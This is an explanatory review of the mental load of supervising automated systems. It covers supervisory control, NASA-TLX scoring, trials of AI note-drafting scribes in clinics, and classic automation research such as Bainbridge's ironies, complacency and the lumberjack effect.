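# The mental load of supervising automated systems, and how work is really divided with digital assistants

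## Supervising an automated system and measuring its mental load

When people hand part of a task to an automated system, they usually remain responsible for the result, so they become the system's supervisors, checking and correcting what it does. For example, a radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical scans, may open a chest scan on which a program has already drawn a box around a possible tumour. Before signing the report, the radiologist has to decide whether the box contains a tumour, a blood vessel or nothing of interest, and whether the program has missed something elsewhere in the image. The program is a digital assistant, meaning software that takes over part of a person's task. Other examples are note-writing tools, factory chatbots and AI agents, which carry out jobs of many steps by themselves.

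Mental load is how much of a person's limited attention and working memory a task takes up. (Engineers usually call it mental workload; educational psychologists study a related concept, cognitive load.) The program spares the radiologist some searching but adds some checking, so it is not obvious whether it lightens the load overall. A further question is why the work so often ends up divided differently from the plan. In the designed division of labour, set out in the manufacturer's manual, the program may find and the doctor judge. In the actual division of labour, the doctor might read the whole scan first and glance at the program's boxes afterwards, while a technician re-sends the images that the program failed to process. Researchers have mostly studied mental load by measuring it and the division of labour by watching people at work, and few studies do both.

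### Five stages of supervision

The standard description of this kind of work is older than today's AI. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it for aircraft, power stations and remotely operated vehicles. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, use the term "supervisory control" for everything a person does when dealing, through a computer, with a complex and partly automatic process. The term draws on an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. The abler the staff, the less the manager has to be involved. In the strict sense, the computer itself acts on the world, as an autopilot does. In a broader sense, it may only transform data into something a person can use, as the radiologist's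 program does when it changes a picture.

Sheridan's cycle has five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn (the 1984 report has "instruct" for "teach"). Planning means deciding what to hand over. The radiologist might use the program on routine chest scans but not on scans taken after surgery, where scars would cause false marks. Teaching turns the plan into instructions for the program, here a setting for how suspicious a spot must look before the program marks it. In monitoring, the radiologist compares the marks with the image and makes small adjustments, such as hiding the faintest marks. Intervening means interrupting the automatic process when small adjustments are not enough. The radiologist might reject a mark, read a difficult scan unaided, or switch the program off because it has begun to mark every rib. Learning means using this experience to improve the next plan. After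 some weeks, the radiologist knows which shapes cause the program to make errors.

The stages feed back into one another at different speeds. The fastest loop is within monitoring, where adjustment follows observation within seconds. A slower one runs from intervening back to teaching, as when the radiologist raises the threshold after a morning of false marks. The slowest runs from learning back to planning and may take months. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework with only the two slower loops, then reworks it into seven stages for people who supervise AI coding agents.

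Because of the loops, saving effort at one stage can add work at another. A careless choice of threshold causes no extra work that day, but the radiologist then dismisses needless marks for weeks. The extra work may also fall to a different person. If the hospital's technical staff choose the threshold, they do the teaching and the radiologist does the extra monitoring.

Monitoring also takes effort when nothing goes wrong. The book chapter *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* likens supervisory control to working "through the medium of a talented assistant", and points out that the supervisor must estimate the state of the system to know whether to step in. Sheridan and Hennessy suggest that load rises with the number of conversions a person must make between what the display shows and what to do about it. A box labelled "0.62" requires several, because the radiologist has to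 recall what the number measures, judge how far to believe it for this patient, and decide whether to order another scan.

How much a supervisor checks a system depends on how much they trust it, whether or not it deserves that trust. Sheridan and Hennessy expected operators who distrust a system to spend much extra time checking it, and beyond some point to prefer doing the task themselves and be more efficient at it. The effort of checking output before relying on it is called the verification burden. The same report cites evidence that relative novices may make the opposite error, handing a task to a computer even though readily available results show that they do it better and faster themselves.

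### Time, load, fatigue and burnout

Studies of digital assistants often treat time spent, mental load, fatigue and burnout as the same thing, although an assistant can improve one and worsen another. Time spent is the duration of the work, such as minutes per scan. Mental load is how demanding the work is during that time. Fatigue is the tiredness that remains after the task is over. Burnout is a lasting state of exhaustion and detachment from work that develops over months.

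Time and mental load can easily change by different amounts, or in opposite directions. In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, a critical review of load measurement in human–computer interaction (HCI), Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) discuss the distinction between the load at a given moment, its peak, its total over the task, and its average, which is the total divided by the time. Suppose a scan takes ten minutes at a steady load of 50, in arbitrary units, and six minutes at 70 with the program. Time falls by 40 per cent and total load by 16 per cent (from 500 to 420), but average load rises by 40 per cent. Whether the program "reduced the load" therefore depends on whether "load" means the total or the average.

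Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, asked people how demanding it was to fill in a long or a short version of a load questionnaire. The long version took a median of 156 seconds and the short one 81, but their average load scores were closer, at 52 and 43 out of 100. Time pressure contributed little to either score, and frustration differed most between the two. The groups had only seven and ten people, so the sizes of these differences mean little, but the ratings did not simply reflect how long the task took.

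Fatigue needs to be measured separately from mental load. NASA, whose questionnaire dominates the field, included a fatigue scale in an early version but dropped it as irrelevant to load, and participants in the development work seemed to regard fatigue as a separate matter. A load score taken after one reading session therefore cannot show how tired a radiologist is at the end of the day. It is an even weaker guide to burnout, which also depends on hours, staffing and how much say people have over their work. Lower burnout does not show that mental load has fallen, either. If burnout falls after a hospital buys a note-writing tool, the notes may be no easier to check, and the doctors may simply be getting home earlier.

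### NASA-TLX

Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed this questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), in the 1980s from experiments that ranged from simple laboratory tasks to simulated flight. It has since spread far beyond aviation. *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) reports that 522 papers at the main conference on human–computer interaction used it between 2006 and 2024. In the systematic review *Examining Mental Workload Relating to Digital Health Technologies in Health Care*, 13 of 25 studies used it or an adapted form.

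A person who has just done a task rates it on six scales, each a line from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. Three concern what the task demanded and three concern how the person coped with it. The person then sees the names of the scales in pairs, fifteen pairs in all, and picks from each pair the one that contributed more to the load of that task. The number of times a scale wins is its weight, from 0 to 5, and the weights always add up to 15. The radiologist's answers after an hour of checking marks might look like this:

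| Scale | What the person rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, searching | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | Pushing, pulling, controlling | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Performance | Own success, from good (0) to poor (100) | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | How hard the person had to work | 60 | 3 | 180 |
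| Frustration | Irritation, stress, discouragement | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Total | | 270 | 15 | 870 |

The weighted score is 870 divided by 15, or 58. Many researchers skip the paired comparisons and use the "raw" score, the plain average of the six ratings, which is 270 divided by 6, or 45. The weighted score is higher because this radiologist gave the highest ratings to the scales that mattered most, and because physical demand, which has almost nothing to do with reading scans, lowers the plain average but has zero weight in the weighted score.

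Hart and Staveland added the weights to reduce differences between raters, but researchers still disagree about whether they are worth using. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) surveyed 550 studies. In the 29 that compared weighted and raw scores, the raw score was sometimes more sensitive, sometimes less and sometimes equally sensitive, and Hart concluded that "it seems you can take your pick". Babaei and colleagues prefer the raw score, partly because the pairwise comparisons behind the weights arbitrarily prevent any scale from counting for more than a third of the total, even if it dominates the task. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo defend the weights as information about where the load comes from. Either method is reasonable if a study uses it consistently.

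Studies calculate load scores in different ways. In Pahr and Di Bartolomeo's experiment, the same ratings from seven people averaged 51.81 raw and 65.29 weighted. Some researchers add up the six ratings instead of averaging them, which would give the radiologist 270. Others shorten the lines or leave scales out. Babaei and colleagues examined 75 conference papers that measured load. Fourteen reported using the raw score and two the weighted one, while most of the rest left it unclear. Fourteen had altered the scales, for instance to seven or ten points, and six had compared load on only some scales. Scores from shortened or differently scored versions therefore cannot be compared directly, since a 45 in one paper and a 58 in another may come from identical answers.

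### The limits of self-rated load

The most serious difficulty with load ratings, which Hart and Staveland recognized, is that there is no "actual" load to check them against. *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* defines load as the burden on a person of reaching a certain level of performance, so it depends on both the person and the task. Hart and Staveland also warn that ratings draw only on what people remember and that preconceptions can bias them. Preconceptions are a particular concern with digital assistants. A radiologist, for example, nearly always knows whether the program is on, and may rate the hour as easier because they expected it to be.

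Researchers also disagree on what they are measuring. Babaei and colleagues cite a review that found 68 definitions of mental load. They also note that a single number has to represent the peak, the average and the total at once. This suits supervision badly, because a quiet hour with one alarming minute may get the same score as an hour of steady moderate work. Good performance on NASA's performance scale does not prove that load was low, since people often keep up their results by trying harder. That scale also runs from good to poor while the others run from low to high, which has confused some people, according to NASA's manual.

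Babaei and colleagues also tested the raw version. They had 98 people type with a single key while groups of letters lit up in turn, slowly for some participants and twice as fast for the others. The fast group needed about twice as many steps per letter, yet rated their load at 48 on average, compared with 52 for the slow group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is a reason for caution, but a limited one, because each participant tried only one speed and had nothing to compare it with. Hart and Staveland had already observed that people disagree about absolute values but rank tasks by load quite consistently. Studies in which the same people do the same work with and without an assistant, and rate each condition soon afterward, deserve more confidence than studies that compare separate groups.

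Other measures avoid some of these problems. In a secondary-task test, the radiologist would press a button at every tone while reading scans; slower responses suggest that the reading leaves less attention to spare. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, and the heart responds to strain. Instruments can track both from moment to moment without relying on memory or opinion, so they could detect a single alarming minute that a later rating would obscure. But the tones add load, and few hospitals would allow them during real diagnosis. Pupils also react to light, which changes with every bright image in a dark reading room, and the heart reacts to movement and worry. Kuo and colleagues add that researchers have not agreed on which bodily signals are most reliable. When these measures and the ratings agree, together they are stronger evidence of a change in load than either is alone. They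 often disagree, possibly because each captures a different part of the load.

There are three competing views of how delegating a task affects the supervisor's mental load. The first is that delegation frees attention and memory for other work. The second is that it replaces the effort of doing the task with the effort of monitoring and checking it, which can be greater. The third is that the effect depends on how staff, managers and rules shape the work around the program, so the same program can reduce the load in one department and increase it in another.

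## The case that delegation lightens the load

People who think delegation frees attention point out that attention and working memory are limited. A doctor may have to listen to a patient, work out a diagnosis and remember three details for the record all at once. If something else remembers the details, the doctor has more capacity for listening and diagnosis. On this view, a digital assistant is a more capable version of aids people have long used for the same purpose, such as shopping lists and calculators.

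Psychologists call the practice cognitive offloading. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define it as using physical action to change how much information a person must process to do a task, "so as to reduce cognitive demand". Everyday examples they give are tilting the head to look at a rotated picture, instead of rotating it mentally, and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. Offloading can also make a later task easier. In an experiment by Storm and Stone, described in *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments*, people who could save one list of words on a computer had less trouble learning a second list, because the first interfered less.

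In one laboratory task, people copy a coloured pattern that stays hidden until they open a window on the screen. Those who open it repeatedly are using the screen in place of their own memory. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* reports that people rely more on the tool when it is easy to use, and more on their own memory when offloading takes extra time or movement. As the paper's subtitle, "Boosting performance but diminishing memory", indicates, people also remember less of what they offload.

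A reminder contains only what its owner typed, so it needs no checking. But a digital assistant that writes a medical note can leave out an allergy or invent a symptom, and the doctor who signs the note is responsible for it. The case for delegation therefore depends on how much effort the checking takes and how serious the mistakes are.

### When handing over a task saves effort

Delegation produces a net saving when

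briefing + checking + (error rate × repair) < doing the task oneself

The error rate here is the share of results that need repair. Suppose, with invented figures, that a doctor needs 10 minutes to write the note for one visit. With a drafting tool, the doctor spends 1 minute giving instructions and 3 minutes reading the draft. Fixing a faulty draft takes 12 minutes, longer than writing the note from scratch, because the doctor must first work out what went wrong.

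| Case | Briefing | Checking | Error rate × repair | Total minutes | Compared with 10 minutes unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draft in five is faulty | 1 | 3 | 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 | 6.4 | Saves 3.6 |
| Half the drafts are faulty | 1 | 3 | 0.5 × 12 = 6 | 10 | Breaks even |
| One draft in five is faulty, and checking is slow | 1 | 8 | 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 | 11.4 | Loses 1.4 |

Checking time matters a lot because the doctor checks every note but repairs only the bad ones. If a note takes 9 minutes to write by hand and a bad draft takes 12 minutes to repair, a tool whose drafts take 3 minutes to check saves time as long as fewer than half of them need repair. If checking takes 8 minutes, fewer than about 8 per cent can need repair (the 1 minute left over divided by 12). Even a perfect tool would then save only a minute per note, and the doctor could not know that it was perfect without checking.

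The totals are averages. At a 20 per cent error rate, four notes in five take 4 minutes and the fifth takes 16, possibly in the middle of a crowded clinic. The condition also assumes that the check catches every fault. A doctor who skims for one minute and misses half the faulty drafts spends only 3.2 minutes per note on average, but one note in ten goes into the record wrong. The patient, or the next doctor to read the note, bears the consequences.

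Users are more likely to benefit from delegation if they choose which tasks to hand over, which is the planning stage in Sheridan's cycle. A doctor might let the tool draft a routine follow-up but write up a complicated case unaided. Delegation can help people who choose well, even if the tool would slow them down on the average task.

Time is only a proxy for mental load. In the 6.4-minute case, total load would still rise if each minute of briefing, checking and repairing were more than about 56 per cent more demanding than a minute of writing. Load can also fall when no time is saved. A doctor who no longer has to remember details while the patient talks may feel less loaded even if the note takes as long to finish as before. The idea of cognitive offloading would predict this, and the trials of note-drafting tools give it some support.

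### Trials of note-drafting tools

The strongest evidence that delegation lightens the load comes from ambient AI scribes, software that records a clinician's conversation with a patient and drafts the clinical note. The clinician still reads, corrects and signs the draft.

Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors from 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a competing tool called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. The trial lasted two months, from November 2024 to January 2025, and its main outcome was time spent writing notes. Relative to the usual-care group, writing time fell by 9.5 per cent with Nabla and by 1.7 per cent with DAX, though the DAX result could easily be due to chance.

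The doctors also rated their task load on a four-question variant of NASA-TLX, scored from 0 to 400. Compared with usual care, the total fell by 39.9 points with DAX and 31.7 with Nabla, or about 10 and 8 points on the familiar scale from 0 to 100. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Nabla, the range of average effects that fit the data, runs from a fall of 63.8 points to a rise of 0.4 on the longer scale, so it just includes no effect. DAX saved no measurable time, yet it reduced load at least as much as Nabla did. This fits the idea that the tools relieve memory more than they shorten the work, but the difference between the two tools is far too small to prove it. Load was a secondary outcome, and Lukac and colleagues ask for larger trials to confirm the result.

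Doctors in the trial used DAX in only 33.5 per cent of visits and Nabla in 29.5 per cent, so the averages include many visits in which they didn't use the tool. This affects the comparison with a smaller study that found a much larger effect.

Hudson, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Cognitive Load*, asked 40 clinicians at the University of Kansas Medical Center to pick two comparable clinic sessions. The clinicians used a drafting tool called Abridge in one session and their usual method in the other, in random order, and rated three of the six NASA-TLX scales after each. With Abridge, mental demand fell from 74 to 38 out of 100, time demand from 72 to 40, and effort from 75 to 40.

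Hudson and colleagues describe this as a difference of 60.7 per cent, which matches the 103-point gap divided by the midpoint of the two scores. Measured against the starting score, as most readers would expect, the fall is 46.6 per cent. It is still large, at about 34 points per scale. Asking the same people soon after each session was a good choice, as it is for all load ratings, but the clinicians knew which method they were using and tried each only once. They did not rate frustration, the scale most likely to reflect a bad draft. One of the paper's authors was chief clinical officer of the company that makes Abridge.

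The two results may be closer than they look. If load fell only in the visits where Lukac's doctors used the tool, an average fall of 10 points at 33.5 per cent use would mean a fall of about 30 points in those visits. The same calculation with Nabla's figures gives about 27. This estimate is crude, because doctors presumably used the tool in visits that suited it, and nobody knows how they weighed different visits when they answered the survey.

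Afshar and colleagues followed 66 clinicians at UW Health, a hospital system in Wisconsin, for 24 weeks in a stepped-wedge trial of Abridge. In this design, everyone eventually gets the tool, in random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison for those who have started. The clinicians gained access in week 1, 7 or 13, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026). *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* explains that the organizers chose the design because giving everyone the tool at once was impractical.

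The trial measured two main outcomes with a questionnaire on professional fulfilment. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that a combined score for work exhaustion and detachment from other people fell by 0.44 on a five-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62). Fulfilment rose by 0.14 (0.004 to 0.28). That rise was not statistically significant, even though its interval excludes zero, because the trial split its 5 per cent allowance for false positives between the two outcomes. Clinicians also spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes.

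Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, tested how far these savings depended on a few extreme days. The reduction in note time held up, but the reduction in work outside working hours fell from half an hour a day to 0.19 hours and was no longer statistically significant once they removed the top 3 per cent of daily observations. They also found no sign that the effect on well-being changed over the trial, which is useful because most studies of these tools are much shorter.

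Burnout differs from mental load, as explained earlier, and this trial provides more evidence about burnout. Afshar and Baumann list task load only among the secondary outcomes. In interviews afterwards, ten participants described lower cognitive load and more attention for the patient, but they had used the tool for most or nearly all of their visits, and seven were very positive about it.

*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) compared notes that the same clinicians wrote with and without Abridge in 14 emergency departments. With the tool, clinicians typed 722 fewer characters, but editing time per note hardly differed (a median of 0.17 minutes longer). The measure started once a first draft existed, whether a person or the program had produced it. Clinicians therefore took about as long to check the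 program's draft as to revise their own, and any saving may lie in composing, which the tool takes over and the measure left out. Because people who write their own notes already spend time checking them, the extra checking to count against a net saving may be smaller than the full reading time suggests.

Whether an AI scribe saves work also depends on what it replaces. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a pilot by Morey and colleagues in which doctors treating adults spent 4.3 minutes in the notes with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. For doctors who had already delegated their notes to a person, the program added work. Switching from human to AI scribes is not rare. At UW Health, the number of clinicians using remote human scribes has dropped from 250 to 35 since the hospital adopted the AI tool.

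The time savings are modest even in the largest comparison, which covered about 1,800 clinicians who adopted AI scribes and 6,770 who did not. According to NEJM Clinician, adopters spent about 2 minutes less in the electronic record per hour of clinical care, from a starting point of 45 to 60 minutes depending on specialty. In Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, Rebecca Mishuris says that such savings are "unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout". Reduced demands on memory and attention could explain the rest of those changes, as could the enthusiasm of clinicians who volunteer.

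### Pooling the trials

Gong, Bang and Lee (2026) published the broadest review of this evidence, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*. They searched four databases for studies from 2015 to January 2026 that measured load or burnout with established questionnaires, and found 21, covering 2,885 professionals in seven countries. They combined results only for the 13 studies of note-drafting tools. The studies of imaging programs and clinical alerts had mixed results and differed too much in design, type of tool and questionnaire to be combined.

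To combine questionnaires of different lengths, the reviewers expressed each change in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual scores spread. Effort fell by 1.29 standard deviations and time demand by 1.46, both large changes. Mental demand also fell by 1.29, but its confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.64 to a rise of 1.07. All three estimates come from the same two studies, neither of which had a control group. The odds of burnout roughly halved (odds ratio 0.47) in three studies that compared clinicians before and after they got the tool, and work exhaustion fell by 0.35 points in another three.

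The reviewers also calculated prediction intervals for exhaustion and burnout. A confidence interval gives the plausible range for the average effect, while a prediction interval gives the range to expect in a new setting, such as the next hospital to buy the tool. The prediction interval for exhaustion runs from a fall of 1.03 to a rise of 0.33, so it includes zero, or no effect. For burnout, the odds ratio ranges from 0.06 to 3.82, which means anything from 94% lower odds to nearly four times the odds. That range also includes no effect, which is an odds ratio of 1.

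The interval for exhaustion is wide because it draws on only three studies, not because their results conflict. The studies agreed closely, with falls of 0.27, 0.44 and 0.33. With three studies, the usual formula multiplies the standard error, the uncertainty in the average, by 12.7, compared with about 2 for a large collection of studies. The standard error here is about 0.054, so the published range extends about 0.68 on either side of −0.35. The next hospital might see no benefit, but the interval reaches zero because researchers have done too few studies, and no study in the group found harm.

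The exhaustion estimate has a different problem because it pools three studies of different tools and outcomes. Garcia and colleagues tested a language model that drafts replies to patients' messages, although Gong and colleagues state that they pooled only note-drafting tools. The 0.44 from Afshar's trial combines exhaustion with detachment. The 0.27 from Lukac's trial averages two tools, as the preprint *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* shows. The direction of the result is probably right, but the exact figure of 0.35 doesn't describe any particular tool or outcome.

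Scale lengths cause another problem in the review's summary of the individual studies. It reports that note-drafting tools reduced load by 24 to 40 points, and compares this with a 10-point threshold for a noticeable difference. The upper figure matches the 39.9 points for DAX in Lukac's trial, which used a 400-point scale. The review also gives Hudson's result as 46.6 per cent in one place and 60.7 per cent in others.

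A before-and-after study that supplied much of the pooled evidence, by Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, used yet another scale. They surveyed 263 clinicians in six American health systems, and load fell by 2.64 points on a 10-point scale, as HealthDay's *Ambient artificial intelligence scribe linked to reduction in burnout* makes clear. Putting the results on one scale changes the picture:

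| Study | Comparison | Published fall in load | Fall on a 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukac and colleagues, DAX | Random groups | 39.9 of 400 | 10 |
| Lukac and colleagues, Nabla | Random groups | 31.7 of 400 | 8 |
| Hudson and colleagues | Same people, one session with each method | 103 of 300 | 34 |
| Olson and colleagues | Before and after, no control group | 2.64 of 10 | 26 |
| Kashiouris and colleagues | Before and after, small survey samples | 40.2 of 100 | 40 |

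The trial with a separate control group found the smallest falls, at or just below the 10-point threshold. The largest fall comes from the weakest survey, in which Kashiouris and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 329 clinicians and received 25 replies before the tool arrived and 15 afterwards, mostly from different people.

The review by Gong and colleagues grades the same evidence in two ways. The text rates the certainty that note-drafting tools reduce load as "moderate" and finds no serious inconsistency or imprecision. The summary table rates certainty as moderate only for effort, with "low" for time demand and "very low" for mental demand, partly because of inconsistency and imprecision. The table's ratings are easier to defend, and mental demand is the scale closest to what most people mean by mental load.

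Nearly all the participants in these studies volunteered or were picked by their employers. *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians* (Stults, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the other source of the pooled load scores, surveyed 100 clinicians whom a Californian health system had selected, including clinical leaders and enthusiasts for medical software. People who sign up for a note-drafting tool are likely to be those who find notes slowest or most tiresome. Writing notes alone takes them more effort than usual, so delegation more easily gives them a net saving. Some also sign up in an especially bad month and would have felt better later without any tool.

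Randomization removes the second of these distortions but not the first. Lukac's and Afshar's trials give a fair estimate for doctors who want such a tool, but they cannot show what would happen if a hospital required every doctor to use one. A trial without an untreated group is weaker still. In *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) gave 160 volunteers two tools in turn. According to *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout*, burnout fell from its starting level with both tools, with no meaningful difference between them. Since every participant had a tool throughout, the fall could reflect the tools, the season or the pleasure of taking part.

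Follow-up typically lasted 8 to 12 weeks. Olson's participants answered their second survey after 30 days, although the review's table gives the period as three to six months. Over a longer time, users may learn where a tool goes wrong and check those places quickly, which reduces the load. They may also come to trust the tool and stop checking, which reduces the load just as much but lets errors through.

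None of the 21 studies measured the verification burden with an established instrument. In principle, a clinician's rating of a whole session includes the effort of checking, so a lower score means a net saving. But the score also falls when clinicians sign drafts without reading them. Doctors in Lukac's trial reported "occasionally" finding clinically significant inaccuracies, so the drafts needed careful reading.

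## The case that delegation replaces doing with monitoring

The trials of note-drafting tools measured ordinary clinic sessions, in which the tools mostly worked. Researchers who studied aircraft and power stations worried more about the rare times when an automated system fails. They argued that a supervisor who no longer does the work must watch it instead, and that watching is harder than it looks. When the system fails, the supervisor has to do the most difficult part of the job without recent practice.

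### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about process plants, where operators in a control room regulate temperatures, pressures and flows. She used "irony" to mean a result that was the direct opposite of what people expected.

Her argument starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator keeps whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which can be "an arbitrary collection of tasks". The operator also has to watch whether the automation is working and, when it is not, take over or call someone more experienced.

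Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator can raise a temperature smoothly with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots, corrects too far and makes the temperature oscillate. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, and classroom teaching cannot replace it, because people learn it by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had acquired through manual control, which the next generation would never have.

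An operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but an operator who has to respond to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time.

These weaknesses matter most when the operator takes over, because by then something has usually gone wrong and routine actions will not work. The operator should then be "more rather than less skilled, and less rather than more loaded, than average". Instead, an out-of-practice operator makes clumsy corrections and then has to correct those too, which adds to the load.

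Monitoring is itself difficult. Companies install automatic control because it makes better decisions than operators, then ask operators to check those decisions. Operators can't follow the decisions at the computer's speed, so they can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Requiring operators to keep a log helps little, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

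Bainbridge supports her argument with scattered studies, and not all of them show that automation adds to the load. Ephrath found that people performed worse with a computer's advice, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. In another study, pilots dealing with aircraft emergencies reported planning further ahead when the autopilot was on, presumably because it freed them to think. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

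### Long watches, lost awareness and misplaced trust

Three lines of experiment help explain why supervisors perform badly at takeover. The oldest began with British airborne radar observers in the Second World War, who missed more German submarines the longer they watched their screens. At the request of the Royal Air Force, Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory with the Clock Test. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial in equal steps for two hours and reported the occasional double step. According to the National Academies chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*, their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and then more slowly. Many later experiments found the same pattern, typically with at least half of the final loss in the first 15 minutes.

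Bainbridge went beyond the evidence in concluding from this research that it was "humanly impossible" to watch for rare faults without an alarm. In several experiments with complex displays, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, although they still missed many signals. Observers also often see as well at the end of a watch as at the start but become less willing to report a signal, perhaps because they have learned how rare signals are. A radiologist who has dismissed forty false marks in a row may dismiss the next one for the same reason.

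A supervisor can also be alert and still not know what is going on. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of a system's current state and what it will do next. A supervisor who has lost it is "out of the loop" and slow to take over. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, and then made the program fail. People with lower awareness took longer to decide after it failed. Awareness depended on how much control people had kept while the program worked, and Endsley and Kiris attributed its loss to the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

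Trust can lead supervisors to stop looking. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simple flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some people, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at catching the malfunctions it missed.

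The constant group included people whose routine was consistently poor, so high reliability alone cannot explain the result. A routine's steady performance may itself discourage checking. When monitoring was their only task, people caught the routine's misses very efficiently, however reliable it was. Complacency therefore looks more like a decision about where to direct limited attention than like laziness. A doctor with a patient in the room and a draft note on the screen has to make the same decision.

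### Eighteen experiments compared

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. They divided work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For the radiologist, a program might sharpen the image, estimate the chance of a tumour, recommend a biopsy or book one. The degree of automation is higher if the program covers later stages or does more within a stage.

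Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the reviewers used the significant differences between conditions to rank them within each experiment, then calculated how strongly those ranks correlated with the degree of automation. The correlation runs from −1, where more automation always went with a lower value, to +1, where it always went with a higher one. It measures how consistent an effect was, but not its size.

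| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance on a second task while the automation worked | 8 | +0.29 |
| Self-rated load | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |

Wickens and his colleagues found that more automation helped while it worked but hurt when it broke down. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. They found no moderate degree of automation that brought the benefits without the harm.

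The reduction in load is the least certain of these results. Load fell with more automation in six of the twelve experiments, rose in two and showed no clear trend in four. The paper gives a 5.6 per cent probability that chance would produce such an average, but its test statistic implies about 11 per cent. Later research on driving is no clearer. Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some studies of partly automated cars found drivers' load at a poor level, while others found it much the same as in manual driving.

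The drawbacks seemed to begin when automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. Six experiments spanned this change, but only two of them tested a breakdown. The average correlation between automation and performance after the breakdown was −0.90, from individual results of −0.82 and −1. If that holds more widely, a program that recommends biopsies carries much more risk than one that only estimates the chance of a tumour. However, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) found lower load and higher awareness when the computer chose among the options. In that experiment, recovery suffered when the computer carried out the actions.

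### Do experts suffer the same costs?

Most of the volunteers in these experiments were students who had only recently learned the task. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and that the pattern disappears in those four. Air traffic controllers, for example, showed no effect of automation on any measure. These four experiments are weak evidence, however, because only the one with the controllers measured performance after a breakdown.

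Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then tested licensed nuclear operating crews in a full-scale simulator. The crews worked through realistic procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerized procedure system. Contrary to the prediction, awareness rose with more automation. Load and performance during failures did not change.

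Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020; DOA means degree of automation) that the procedure system never failed. The failure was in a plant valve, which a working assistant might well help a crew deal with. They also objected that the awareness test asked which readings mattered, when a crew in trouble needs to know the current readings. Operators did rate themselves as more out of the loop with more automation. With only eight crews in each order of conditions, the study could also have missed a real effect on performance.

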